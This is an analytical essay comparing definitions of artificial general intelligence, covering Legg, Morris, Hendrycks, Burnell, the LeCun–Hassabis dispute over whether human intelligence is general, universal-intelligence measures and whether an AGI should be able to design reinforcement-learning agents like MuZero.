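Learning is also much easier to demonstrate over a short period. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games in which players must discover the rules and goals. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. It scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize warned that even a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. These results matter for any definition of AGI based on learning, but learning a profession requires much more than working out the rules of a game. Testing whether an AI can learn a profession would take months or years.

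### Whether the wide definition describes superintelligence

The July 2025 critic says that a system that can do everything the best humans can do is already called superintelligence. If so, the wide definition makes "AGI" a second term for the same thing.

Matching the best humans, as the wide definition requires, would still fall short of the usual definitions of superintelligence. Morris and colleagues reserve their top level for systems that outperform 100% of humans at a wide range of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues, following Bostrom, require a superintelligence to greatly exceed human performance in virtually every domain. Legg says he has tried several times to define it and found a significant problem each time, but he too has in mind something far beyond human ability.

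The wide definition of AGI also differs from superintelligence in that it sets no time limit. A group of AI systems that needed three centuries to repeat the last three centuries of science would meet the scientific part of the definition. But it would fall far short of Ngo's usual idea of superintelligence, a system that outdoes all of humanity working together for a year.

In practice, though, the critic has a point, because AI abilities do not improve evenly. Legg mentions that language models could speak about 150 languages while still struggling to tell which of two cars in a picture was really bigger when one was further away. A system's weakest ability is the last to reach the human standard, and by then its other abilities may be far above that standard. This effect is stronger when the standard is the best humans. A system that had only just matched the best novelists might have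 overtaken the best mathematicians years earlier.

The first system to meet the wide definition could easily be superhuman at most things, even though the definition differs from superintelligence. This makes the definition a poor early warning. The critic also suspects that a misaligned system, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, would be about as dangerous if it matched the best humans as if it far exceeded them. Morris and colleagues partly agree, since they expect many extreme risks to emerge at their two highest levels, the lower of which requires only the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

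### Minimal AGI and full AGI

Legg keeps both standards, calling them minimal AGI and full AGI. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including extraordinary feats such as inventing new theories in physics or composing great symphonies.

He chose the minimum for much the same reason as the critic. A lower bar would admit systems that fail at things we expect of people, and a higher one would require things that many people cannot do. But he also thinks that minimal AGI, with only typical human abilities, would leave open the important question of whether its developers understand everything needed for exceptional ones. Full AGI would show that they do.

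In December 2025 Legg did not think minimal AGI existed yet. He said AI systems were still poor at learning new skills over long periods and at some visual reasoning, such as counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram. He guessed that minimal AGI was about two years away, and The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expected full AGI three to six years after that.

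Legg's test for minimal AGI has two phases. The system first takes perhaps thousands of tests for which researchers know how people typically perform, and failing any of them disqualifies it. If it passes, a team gets a month or more to look for another cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot, and may examine the system's internals. If the team finds no such task, Legg would accept the system as AGI for practical purposes.

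Taken literally, this test would also exclude most people. Suppose the test has 1,000 tasks, that 99% of people can do each one, and that success on one is independent of success on the others. The chance that a given person can do all of them is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. Real abilities are correlated, so more people than that would pass. But many people cannot recognise faces, read a map or carry a tune, and a team that studied any one person for a month would surely find a task that person could not do.

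It is reasonable to demand that AI have fewer gaps than a person. When one person cannot read maps, somebody else in the group usually can, but if an AI model cannot, none of its copies can either. A weakness that hardly matters in one person could therefore matter a great deal in a model that a company uses for everything. This stricter standard also means that minimal AGI is not simply the level of an average human.

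### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues, who include Legg, define a series of levels instead of a single threshold. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. They class Deep Blue as an Exceptional narrow system and the ChatGPT of 2023 as an Emerging general one.

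The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a system's English writing is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English, because beating people who do not know the language would prove nothing. This is sensible for a single task, but a Competent AGI must match the median skilled adult on *most* cognitive tasks. It would have to translate like a translator, program like a programmer and interpret scans like a radiologist. Nobody has more than a small fraction of all specialist skills, so no human would qualify as a Competent AGI if the tasks included enough specialist work.

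The framework nevertheless treats Competent AGI as the best match for many earlier definitions, including Legg's. The match is imperfect because people can typically do much less than the median specialist in each field. The size of the difference depends on which tasks are included, which Morris and colleagues leave for others to decide. They also do not specify what share of tasks a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high but below 100%, since individual people have uneven abilities too "but are generally intelligent". Allowing a system to fail some tasks is an advantage over Legg's test.

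The framework does not set a time limit, and it leaves open whether people may use tools, including AI. Morris and colleagues suggest the answer should depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a person driving a modern car with safety technology, because that is what it would replace.

### A well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues offer an alternative to the wide definition. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They explicitly reject the combined knowledge and skills of all such adults as the standard, calling that a "superhuman aggregate".

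To make their definition measurable, Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides intelligence into broad abilities such as reasoning and memory. Psychologists developed the theory from more than a century of research into which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues test ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and a system needs 100% to be an AGI.

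| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

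Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only these two models in August 2026, so it is unclear how Astra or its rivals would score.

GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories because it could not retain what it learned from one conversation to the next. The tests require a system to recall, for instance, the name of someone it met yesterday or the main conflict in a film it saw last weekend. Developers can partly make up for this by giving a model a huge amount of text to read before each answer, or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the missing ability. One critic asked why written reasoning isn't a contortion too, since it uses a model's skill with language to make up for weak logic. GPT-5 could reason in writing when it took the tests, and it is hard to see a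 principle that would allow this but forbid the other workarounds.

The total can also mislead. An ordinary average lets excellent mathematics make up for having no memory, even though Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. They acknowledge that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines the scores in a way that penalises imbalance. A simple way to do this is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The paper instead averages over a range of lenient and strict formulas, which lowers GPT-5's score from 57% to about 24%.

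This definition also excludes many people. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything they test, which is much more than having a college degree. A deaf adult would lose most of the 10% for auditory processing, and someone with slow reactions would lose part of the 10% for speed, but nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. The battery is better for finding out what a system lacks than for defining AGI.

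One of the battery's speed tests requires the system to draw as many circles as it can in 20 seconds, so a brilliant but slow system could never reach 100%. The memory tests cover days or a week. But no test lasts anything like the years that Wiles or Einstein needed, so a system could pass them all without being able to do research of that kind.

### A representative sample of adults

Burnell and colleagues object that earlier attempts to measure AGI, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with people. They set no pass mark for their own ten faculties, but they say that a system below the human median on any of them would probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many situations, and one in the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample.

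Being above the median on every faculty is rarer than being above it on any one. Half the sample is above the median on each faculty, but these are not always the same people. If the ten scores were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Mental abilities are correlated, however, and if every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, the figure would be one in 11. In that case, a system that only just beat the median on each faculty would still be more consistently able than about 91% of the people in the comparison.

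Burnell and colleagues are more flexible about the senses than Hendrycks and colleagues. They note that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, though each extra one probably helps. They measure abilities that contribute to creativity, such as switching between ways of thinking, but do not score creativity separately, because judgements of quality are subjective and depend on the field. A system could therefore do very well on the framework without ever producing anything like a new theory or a new style of painting, which Legg requires for full AGI.

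### Which human, how much time and which tools

| Definition | Which human | How much time | Which tools | Would an ordinary adult qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | People in general, on tasks they can typically do | Not stated, but includes learning a job | Not stated | Not if one failure disqualifies her |
| Full AGI (Legg) | The most exceptional people | Not stated, but includes creating theories and symphonies | Not stated | No |
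| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | The median skilled adult, on most cognitive tasks | Not stated | Left open | No, if the tasks include much specialist work |
| AGI score of 100% (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A well-educated adult who is proficient in all ten abilities | From seconds to about a week, with speed scored separately | No outside search in memory tests | Probably not |
| Above the median on all ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | A representative sample of adults with secondary education | Not stated, with speed measured separately | The same for people and AI | Perhaps one in 11 |
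| Wide definition | All of humanity, including groups | As long as people need | Anything people can use except AI | No |

A definition of AGI can set the ability of the humans used for comparison separately from the time they get. The complaint that a definition excludes most people is about ability, and lowering the standard to ordinary adults does not require a short time limit. A reader of the July 2025 post suggested defining AGI as the ability to do every computer task as well as the median human after a month of training. The reader argued that most people do not know the rules of chess, but we would still expect an AGI to play a reasonable game.

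The critic liked the idea but replaced the month with however much training the task requires. That gives ordinary people years to learn bookkeeping or programming, so the standard covers much of the work people do at computers. It also tests learning without requiring genius. But a median person with the best training in physics would still not have discovered general relativity, so the standard is too low for anyone who thinks an AGI must be able to make such discoveries.

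## Whether human intelligence is general in the first place

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that people's impression of being general is "simply an illusion". Most people who argue about AGI assume that human intelligence is general and disagree only about how much of it a machine must match. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports LeCun's remarks and the public reply from Hassabis, who called him "just plain incorrect".

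If LeCun is right, a machine that matched people would be human-like without being general. This would be equally a problem whether AGI is defined by what people can do in ten minutes or by what they can do in centuries.

### LeCun's case that people are specialised

LeCun often uses chess as an example. In his interview with James Manyika, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he points out that a $30 gadget can beat people at it. Playing well means searching through a fast-growing tree of moves and replies, and he thinks people have too little memory to do this properly. Computers are also far better at calculating tables of logarithms, which people used to do for a living. LeCun concludes that humans evolved to be good at what helped them survive and mistake this for being good at everything.

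He gives a more abstract argument in an older interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose someone cut these fibres in a baby and inserted a device that reconnected them in a fixed random order. The brain would still receive all the information, but signals from neighbouring points in the scene would arrive far apart. Neurons in the visual cortex mostly connect to other neurons nearby, so LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

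He then counts the things a brain could conceivably learn to recognise. If each fibre is either on or off, a million fibres can form 2^1,000,000 patterns. A rule for recognising something gives a yes or a no for every pattern, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules. (The transcript of the interview gives the first number for both.) The visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of these rules. LeCun thinks people don't notice the rest because they cannot imagine problems outside their comprehension. He compares this to a gas. We can measure its pressure and temperature, and we treat the motion of its individual molecules as heat, but that motion may have a strong structure that people cannot perceive.

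The scrambled-eye example shows a real limit of the visual cortex, but people could probably get around it. Nicolas Le Roux, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues studied almost the same puzzle in 2007. They scrambled the pixels of every photograph in the same way and found that a program needed only about a thousand images to work out roughly where a thousand pixels belonged, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Given time and equipment, engineers with recordings from the child's optic nerve could presumably do something similar and build a device that put the signals back in order.

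The counting argument has a different weakness: almost none of those rules contain anything to learn. Ten fibres alone give 1,024 patterns and 2^1,024 rules. Fewer than 2^1,000 of those rules can be described in under 1,000 bits, so at most about one in 17 million is even slightly simpler than a complete list of its 1,024 answers. The rest are essentially random lists. With a million fibres, writing down a typical rule would take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. No computer could handle such a rule either, so every possible mind is specialised by this standard, and the argument is not evidence about humans in particular.

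### The no-free-lunch theorem

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun later co-wrote, argues that definitions of AGI which claim true generality conflict with the no-free-lunch theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that no learning method is better than any other when you average over every possible problem. David Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved one for search and optimisation in 1997.

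A lamp that is either on or off each evening shows why. A learner sees whether the lamp is lit on Monday and Tuesday, then has to predict Wednesday. One learner, Repeat, predicts that Wednesday will be the same as Tuesday, and another, Switch, predicts the opposite. There are eight possible on-off sequences for the three evenings.

| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Repeat | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
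| On | On | On | Right | Wrong |
| On | On | Off | Wrong | Right |
| On | Off | On | Wrong | Right |
| On | Off | Off | Right | Wrong |
| Off | On | On | Right | Wrong |
| Off | On | Off | Wrong | Right |
| Off | Off | On | Wrong | Right |
| Off | Off | Off | Right | Wrong |

Each learner is right four times out of eight. A cleverer method would do no better, because whatever happens on Monday and Tuesday, the lamp is on in one of the two remaining sequences on Wednesday and off in the other.

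The result depends on counting all eight sequences equally. Real lamps tend to stay as they are until someone touches them, so Repeat would usually win. The theorem therefore rules out a learner that is better than others at every conceivable problem, but not one that is good at nearly all the problems that arise in a world with regularities. Hassabis agrees that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kind of problem it is learning, so the theorem does not settle his disagreement with LeCun.

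Goldfeder and colleagues also make a version of the argument based on resources. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better at them. But a general learner doesn't have to prepare for every task in advance. A person can put off spending energy on learning Portuguese until she needs it.

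### The brain as an approximate Turing machine

Hassabis says that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would mean acting intelligently in every computable environment. Hassabis calls a system general if its architecture can, "in the Turing Machine sense", learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He considers both human brains and AI foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses) to be approximate Turing machines.

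A Turing machine is an imaginary device that Turing described in 1936. It has an endless paper tape divided into squares. At each step it reads the symbol in one square, and a fixed table of instructions determines what it writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which instruction comes next. With the right table, it can carry out any calculation that consists of definite steps, which is what "computable" means here.

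Turing modeled his machine on a clerk who calculates with pencil and paper, so a patient person can do whatever a Turing machine does by looking up each instruction and following it. The match is only approximate because a person's lifespan and supply of paper are limited.

But following a program is different from learning one. Someone who worked through a chess program by hand would play excellent moves without understanding any of them. An ordinary laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, but it learns nothing until somebody installs a program that learns. Hassabis's argument also requires that the brain can find the right program from experience.

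Taken strictly, that claim is too strong even for an ideal computer. In the 1960s E. Mark Gold proved that no single program can learn every computable rule from examples, even with unlimited time, memory and data. Learning a rule here means eventually settling on a correct version of it.

The claim becomes true if the rules are ones that a program can compute within a known number of steps. A learner can then test every possible program, starting with the shortest, on the examples it has seen and discard any that gives a wrong answer. With enough examples, it will settle on a correct program. But if that program is 100 bits long, there are about 10^30 candidates of that length, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

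A programmer could write this learner in an afternoon. With unlimited time and data, it can learn a wider range of things than any person could, yet nobody would call it an AGI. So a definition of generality that allows unlimited time is too easy to meet.

Hassabis's remark about foundation models raises the same problem. If being an approximate Turing machine were enough for general intelligence, the models of 2025 would already have had it. But Hassabis did not count them as AGI. His definition requires all human cognitive capabilities, which is much more than the kind of generality he defended against LeCun.

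### How the answer depends on time

Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, which they consider "far from an obvious fact", this is beside the point, because people have finite memory, time and attention and can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, they argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better.

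Suppose a chess program examines ten million positions before it moves. If Carlsen followed the same program by hand and spent one minute on each position, he would need 19 years for one move. Given centuries to finish the game, he could play as well as the machine, but he could not do so under normal time limits. LeCun and Hassabis could agree on both facts, but they disagree about which one matters when deciding whether human intelligence is general.

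The wide definition falls between the two cases. It allows only as much time as people could have, so a method that takes 40 trillion years does not count as a human achievement. People also have better ways to use long periods than following a program by hand. Over several decades, they developed computers and wrote programs that beat every human at chess. Those programs are human achievements, and so is the $30 gadget in LeCun's example.

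Hassabis's best argument is of this kind and doesn't rely on Turing machines. He finds it amazing that people could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Byrnes makes much the same argument from farming and rockets. It counts against the idea that people are narrowly specialised, though it doesn't prove that they can learn anything computable.

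Goldfeder and colleagues object that this reasoning is circular, because it defines generality in human terms and then finds that humans have it. People naturally count the inventions they value. But to show that something important lies outside the human range, LeCun needs a problem that has a structure to discover and that people could not solve even with a lot of time and equipment. His examples do not meet this condition, and neither does echolocation, which Goldfeder and colleagues mention. Some animals echolocate far better than people, but people have built sonar. LeCun could reply that nobody can name the problems people cannot conceive of, which may be true but makes his claim very hard to test.

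Part of the dispute is about vocabulary. LeCun told Manyika he had no doubt that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, and is happy to call that "human-level AI". According to a comment on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a reasonable version of his position would be a complaint only about terminology. Even if everyone adopted LeCun's term, they would still have to decide whether "human-level" means what a person can do in an hour or what humanity can do in a century.

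His own account of intelligence is closer to the wide definition than to a short test. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, he argues that intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training, rather than in accumulated knowledge or skills. Byrnes holds a similar view. A test lasting a few minutes can include only small problems of this kind.

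### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence in 2007 that does not refer to humans at all:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Σ adds up the results for every computable environment, and the total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

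The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments much more weight than complex ones. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, while one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Raising the reward in the first environment by 0.01 adds about ten times as much to the total as going from complete failure to complete success in the second. This unequal weighting lets Legg and Hutter avoid the no-free-lunch theorem, which depends on treating all problems equally.

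Goldfeder and colleagues call this definition infeasible because no finite system could be strong in every computable environment. But the formula doesn't require that. It scores every agent, and an agent can score highly while failing in most complicated environments. Their other objection, that nobody can use the formula as a practical test, is stronger, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Hutter also wrote that they would have to solve various practical problems before the formula could be used as a test.

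The complexity of an environment also depends on the programming language used to describe it. In a language with a single command for "play chess", chess is extremely simple. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad choice of language can give even the theoretically ideal agent a terrible score. Legg later suggested using people as the reference machine. That would settle the choice, but the measure would then depend on what is simple for humans, which is what LeCun objects to.

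Universal intelligence does not exactly match either definition of AGI. An agent that needs many attempts to learn a game loses reward along the way, so learning slowly from experience lowers its score. However, the formula does not limit how long the agent can compute between moves. A program that computed for a thousand years before each move would get the same score as one that made the same moves instantly.

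### Intelligence with limited resources

Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. By this definition, an intelligent system has limited computing power, has to respond in real time, and must be open to tasks its designers did not anticipate. The learner that tries every possible program does not qualify, because it works only with unlimited time.

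Wang's definition excludes infinite time, but it gives no reason to define AGI by what people can do in ten minutes rather than ten years, because resources can be insufficient over long periods too. Wiles had seven years for Fermat's Last Theorem and still had to choose which ideas to pursue. The definition also sets no minimum level of ability, so a system much less capable than a person could count as intelligent.

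In a 2025 overview of AGI research, Michael Timothy Bennett likewise treats intelligence as adaptation and describes AGI as an "artificial scientist". This is a higher standard than Wang's definition, and it suggests judging AGI over long periods. A scientist has to discover things nobody knows, and experiments can take months or years however fast the scientist thinks. But an artificial scientist would not need to compose symphonies, which Hassabis would require.

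Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace the concept of AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They argue that this gives a clear measure of progress, while testing skills one by one is hopeless because the list never ends.

Speed of learning is hard to measure. Suppose one system learns 95 of 100 new jobs in a day each but never learns the other five, while another learns all 100 but takes a month over each. A company in a hurry would prefer the first system, but the second fits the wide definition better. Testers would also have to choose the 100 jobs, so they would still need a list. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open what counts as useful.

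Ngo's t-AGI limits only the humans' time, while SAI is measured by the machine's learning time and its definition does not specify how long the humans get. If "any task humans can do" includes proving Fermat's Last Theorem over seven years, an SAI must be able to learn to do everything the wide definition covers, and do it better than people.

The case for SAI also relies on the claim that specialists beat generalists. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and doubt that one AI will be the best at both predicting protein shapes and folding laundry. But the agents that wrote the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026 ran on Claude, a general-purpose model that people also use to write emails. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that many seemingly general models succeed by sending each query to specialised parts of the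 network, but a model that works this way can still be general as a whole.

### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that calling a system an AGI means nothing until someone specifies the tasks. In his framework, the claim has the form

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

where A is the system, T is the set of tasks, μ is how likely each task is to come up, and Π is the method of scoring. (This μ has nothing to do with the environments in Legg and Hutter's formula.) B is the budget, which covers computing power, memory, practice, time and the use of tools. Majumdar thinks humans do not satisfy any formal notion of generality either, because their abilities reflect the narrow range of tasks that their surroundings and culture present.

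His first theorem is that the same system can be an AGI for one distribution of tasks and not for another. The proof takes a task that the system does well and one that it does badly, then considers a distribution containing only the first and another containing only the second. For example, a program that translates well but cannot drive would pass if every task were translation and fail if every task were driving. The theorem is correct, but nobody would seriously propose either distribution, and the proof does not show that a system could pass on one reasonable mix of human work and fail on another. The example also shows a problem with Majumdar's requirement of breadth, which a system can meet by doing a single task well if no other task ever comes up.

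Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can stop a system from being an AGI, as long as it fails some task. His proof doesn't establish this, because a tiny change can disqualify a system only if it is already close to the required success rate. If a system has to succeed on 95% of tasks and currently succeeds on 99%, at least four percentage points of the distribution would have to shift towards tasks it cannot do before it failed the requirement.

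Still, Majumdar's main point shows a gap in time-limited definitions. Ngo requires a t-AGI to beat most experts on "most cognitive tasks", but whether a system meets that requirement depends on how the tasks are weighted. Weighting them by how often people do them makes writing messages far more important than neurosurgery, while weighting every occupation equally makes neurosurgery as important as office work. A system could therefore be a one-hour AGI under one weighting but not the other.

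The wide definition mostly avoids this problem because it requires everything humans can achieve, so nobody has to decide how much each task counts. In another theorem, Majumdar proves that a system's worst average score, over all possible distributions of a finite set of tasks, equals its score on its worst task. He presents this as showing that AGI cannot be independent of the distribution, but a system can pass under every distribution provided it passes every task, which is what the wide definition requires. The drawback is that the definition doesn't distinguish a system that can do everything humans have achieved except compose a decent fugue from one that can do almost nothing, since both fail.

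## The argument that an AGI should be able to design good reinforcement-learning agents

The wide definition requires an AGI to match everything humans can achieve, and people have built machines that learn. That leads to a short argument:

1. Humans, given time, collaboration and resources, have designed good reinforcement-learning agents (RL agents).
2. An AGI can do whatever humans can achieve given time, collaboration and resources.
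3. So an AGI can design good RL agents.

The second premise is the wide definition of AGI. Anyone who accepts that definition can dispute only the first premise or the meaning of "good". Someone who thinks an AGI need only match an average adult can reject both the second premise and the conclusion, since very few adults have ever designed an RL agent.

Samuel Allen Alexander's 2021 workshop paper, *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, makes almost this argument. It replies to *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which suggested that an agent good enough at maximising reward in a rich environment would develop perception, language, social intelligence and most other abilities along the way. Alexander noticed that this list left out the ability researchers use to design RL agents. He argues that if an AGI must have every kind of intelligence within human reach, it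 must have this one too. He takes no position on whether computers will ever acquire it.

Alexander uses "design" to mean writing the code of a new agent, as someone might write a poem. An agent that changes its own policy as it learns has not designed anything, just as a person who reads a book has not designed a human being. Typing out code that somebody else supplied does not count either.

Alexander also rejects a time limit on the tasks an AGI should be able to do. Silver, Singh and colleagues describe agents that have to act in real time, because a lion may attack while the agent is still deciding whether to run, so one could object that designing an RL agent takes far too long to belong in their theory. Alexander replies that an AGI should be capable of whatever humans are capable of, whether they are panicking in front of a lion, enjoying a sabbatical or "collaborating in a huge elite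 well-funded team". He would give the AGI similar resources, including n AGIs if the job takes n people. His conclusion may therefore be true of a group of AI systems but not of any single one.

### What people have designed

The best evidence for the first premise is a series of five agents that DeepMind developed between 2013 and 2019. People wrote the agents' code before AI coding assistants were useful for such work, so the agents count as human achievements even if the definition excludes what people achieve with the help of AI.

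The correction rule in the five-square game is called Q-learning, and Chris Watkins published it in 1989. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) replaced the table of estimates with a neural network that took the screen of a video game as input. DeepMind called this a deep Q-network, or DQN. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained it on 49 Atari games, one at a time, with the same method and settings for each. It received only the pixels and the score, and overall it played about as well as a professional games tester. However, it had the equivalent of about 38 days of play at each game, while the tester had practised for about two hours.

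*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) then introduced AlphaGo. One network suggests promising moves, another estimates who is winning, and a search program uses both to explore how the game might continue. The first network learned by imitating expert players and then improved by playing against versions of itself. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in October 2015, and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016.

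*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a later program, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It started with random moves and learned only by playing itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

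AlphaZero's designers still had to program in the rules, which it used to work out what position each possible move would lead to. MuZero learned to plan without them. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it to turn what it observes into a string of numbers, and to predict how those numbers would change after a given move. It also uses the numbers to predict the reward, the best next moves and the eventual result, and it plans by searching through these predictions. The numbers don't have to represent a board, as long as the predictions are right. MuZero still received a list of legal moves for its actual position, but it had to learn what could happen after that.

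| Agent | Authors of the paper | What it learned | What the designers supplied | Computing used for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 19 | 49 Atari games | Pixels and score | About 38 days' worth of play per game |
| AlphaGo (2016) | 20 | Go | Rules and expert games | About 150 GPU-weeks to imitate experts, then 50 GPUs for a day of self-play, plus the second network |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 17 | Go | Rules | Three days for the version that AlphaZero later beat |
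| AlphaZero (2017) | 13 | Chess, shogi and Go | Rules | 5,064 TPUs for 9 hours (chess), 12 hours (shogi) and 34 hours (Go) |
| MuZero (2019) | 12 | Chess, shogi, Go and 57 Atari games | Legal moves in the current position, and results | 1,016 TPUs per board game, 40 per Atari game |

GPUs and TPUs are chips that run neural networks quickly. The figures for AlphaGo come from *Paper discussion*, a Go forum thread where players went through the paper's details. AlphaZero used most of its chips, 5,000 of them, to play 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, or about 1,400 per second. One of these chips alone would have needed about five years.

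The five papers have 44 different authors. David Silver, Ioannis Antonoglou and Demis Hassabis are on all five. These lists leave out most of the people the agents depended on, such as the engineers who designed the chips. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes AlphaGo as the culmination of decades of work by many researchers. AlphaGo's search method, for example, dates from 2006, and the 2013 Atari paper started from a backgammon program from the early 1990s.

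The first premise is therefore true, but the achievement took a few dozen people about six years, using thousands of specialised chips and building on half a century of published ideas.

### Three meanings of "good"

A reinforcement-learning agent that learns to win at noughts and crosses is good enough for a programming class but has no value as research. "Good" can have at least three meanings in this argument, and some are much harder to satisfy than others.

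The easiest kind of agent design is applying a known method to a new task. After DeepMind published its Atari results, Andrej Karpathy wrote a simplified agent that learned to play Pong using a single hidden layer of 200 artificial neurons. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes a later project in which the designers built their own version of Pong, trained an agent on it and made a display to help people understand what the agent was doing. They had to write working code and choose sensible settings, but they already knew the general approach would work. Plaat's textbook is meant to teach this skill in one semester to graduate students who can already program.

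Adapting a known method where it fails is harder. DQN scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must climb ladders, avoid a skull and reach a key before earning any points. An agent that starts by pressing buttons at random almost never reaches the key, so it has almost no reward to learn from.

Suppose a reward requires 20 correct moves in a row, with four options each time. Random play succeeds about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. If the agent starts from a position where someone has already made the first 15 moves, it needs only five more and succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. Hosu and Rebedea (2016) applied this idea in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* by starting the agent's practice from positions saved during human play. The agent did substantially better than earlier learning methods at *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private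 Eye*, two games with few rewards. Two people were enough for this project, but they had to understand why the standard method failed and find a remedy.

The third and hardest sense is inventing a better method, as the designers of DQN, AlphaZero and MuZero did. Inventing differs from adapting in degree, since MuZero is itself an adaptation of AlphaZero. But MuZero's method works more widely than an adaptation such as starting an agent from human positions, which helps when somebody can already play part of the game. MuZero improved on the best earlier results in both Atari games and Go.

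Alexander more ambitiously expects a good agent to be general-purpose, so an agent that learns chess should also be able to learn backgammon, without built-in knowledge of either game. AlphaZero's method comes close to this for board games, but each trained program can play only one. Plaat points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. If "good" meant general enough to learn anything people can learn, the first premise would imply that people have already built an AGI, and it could no longer be taken as an accepted fact in the argument.

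Alexander considers ranking agents by a single number, such as the measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), but no program can calculate that measure exactly. It is enough for the argument to specify a set of tasks and which of the three kinds of design an AGI has to manage. Requiring only the first kind would be strange, because people have done all three. An AI system that can only repeat published methods therefore fails the wide definition, even if its agents play extremely well.

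### How much time the argument needs

If AGI is defined as matching people at everything they can do in ten minutes, a system could qualify without being able to design MuZero, because nobody can design MuZero in that time.

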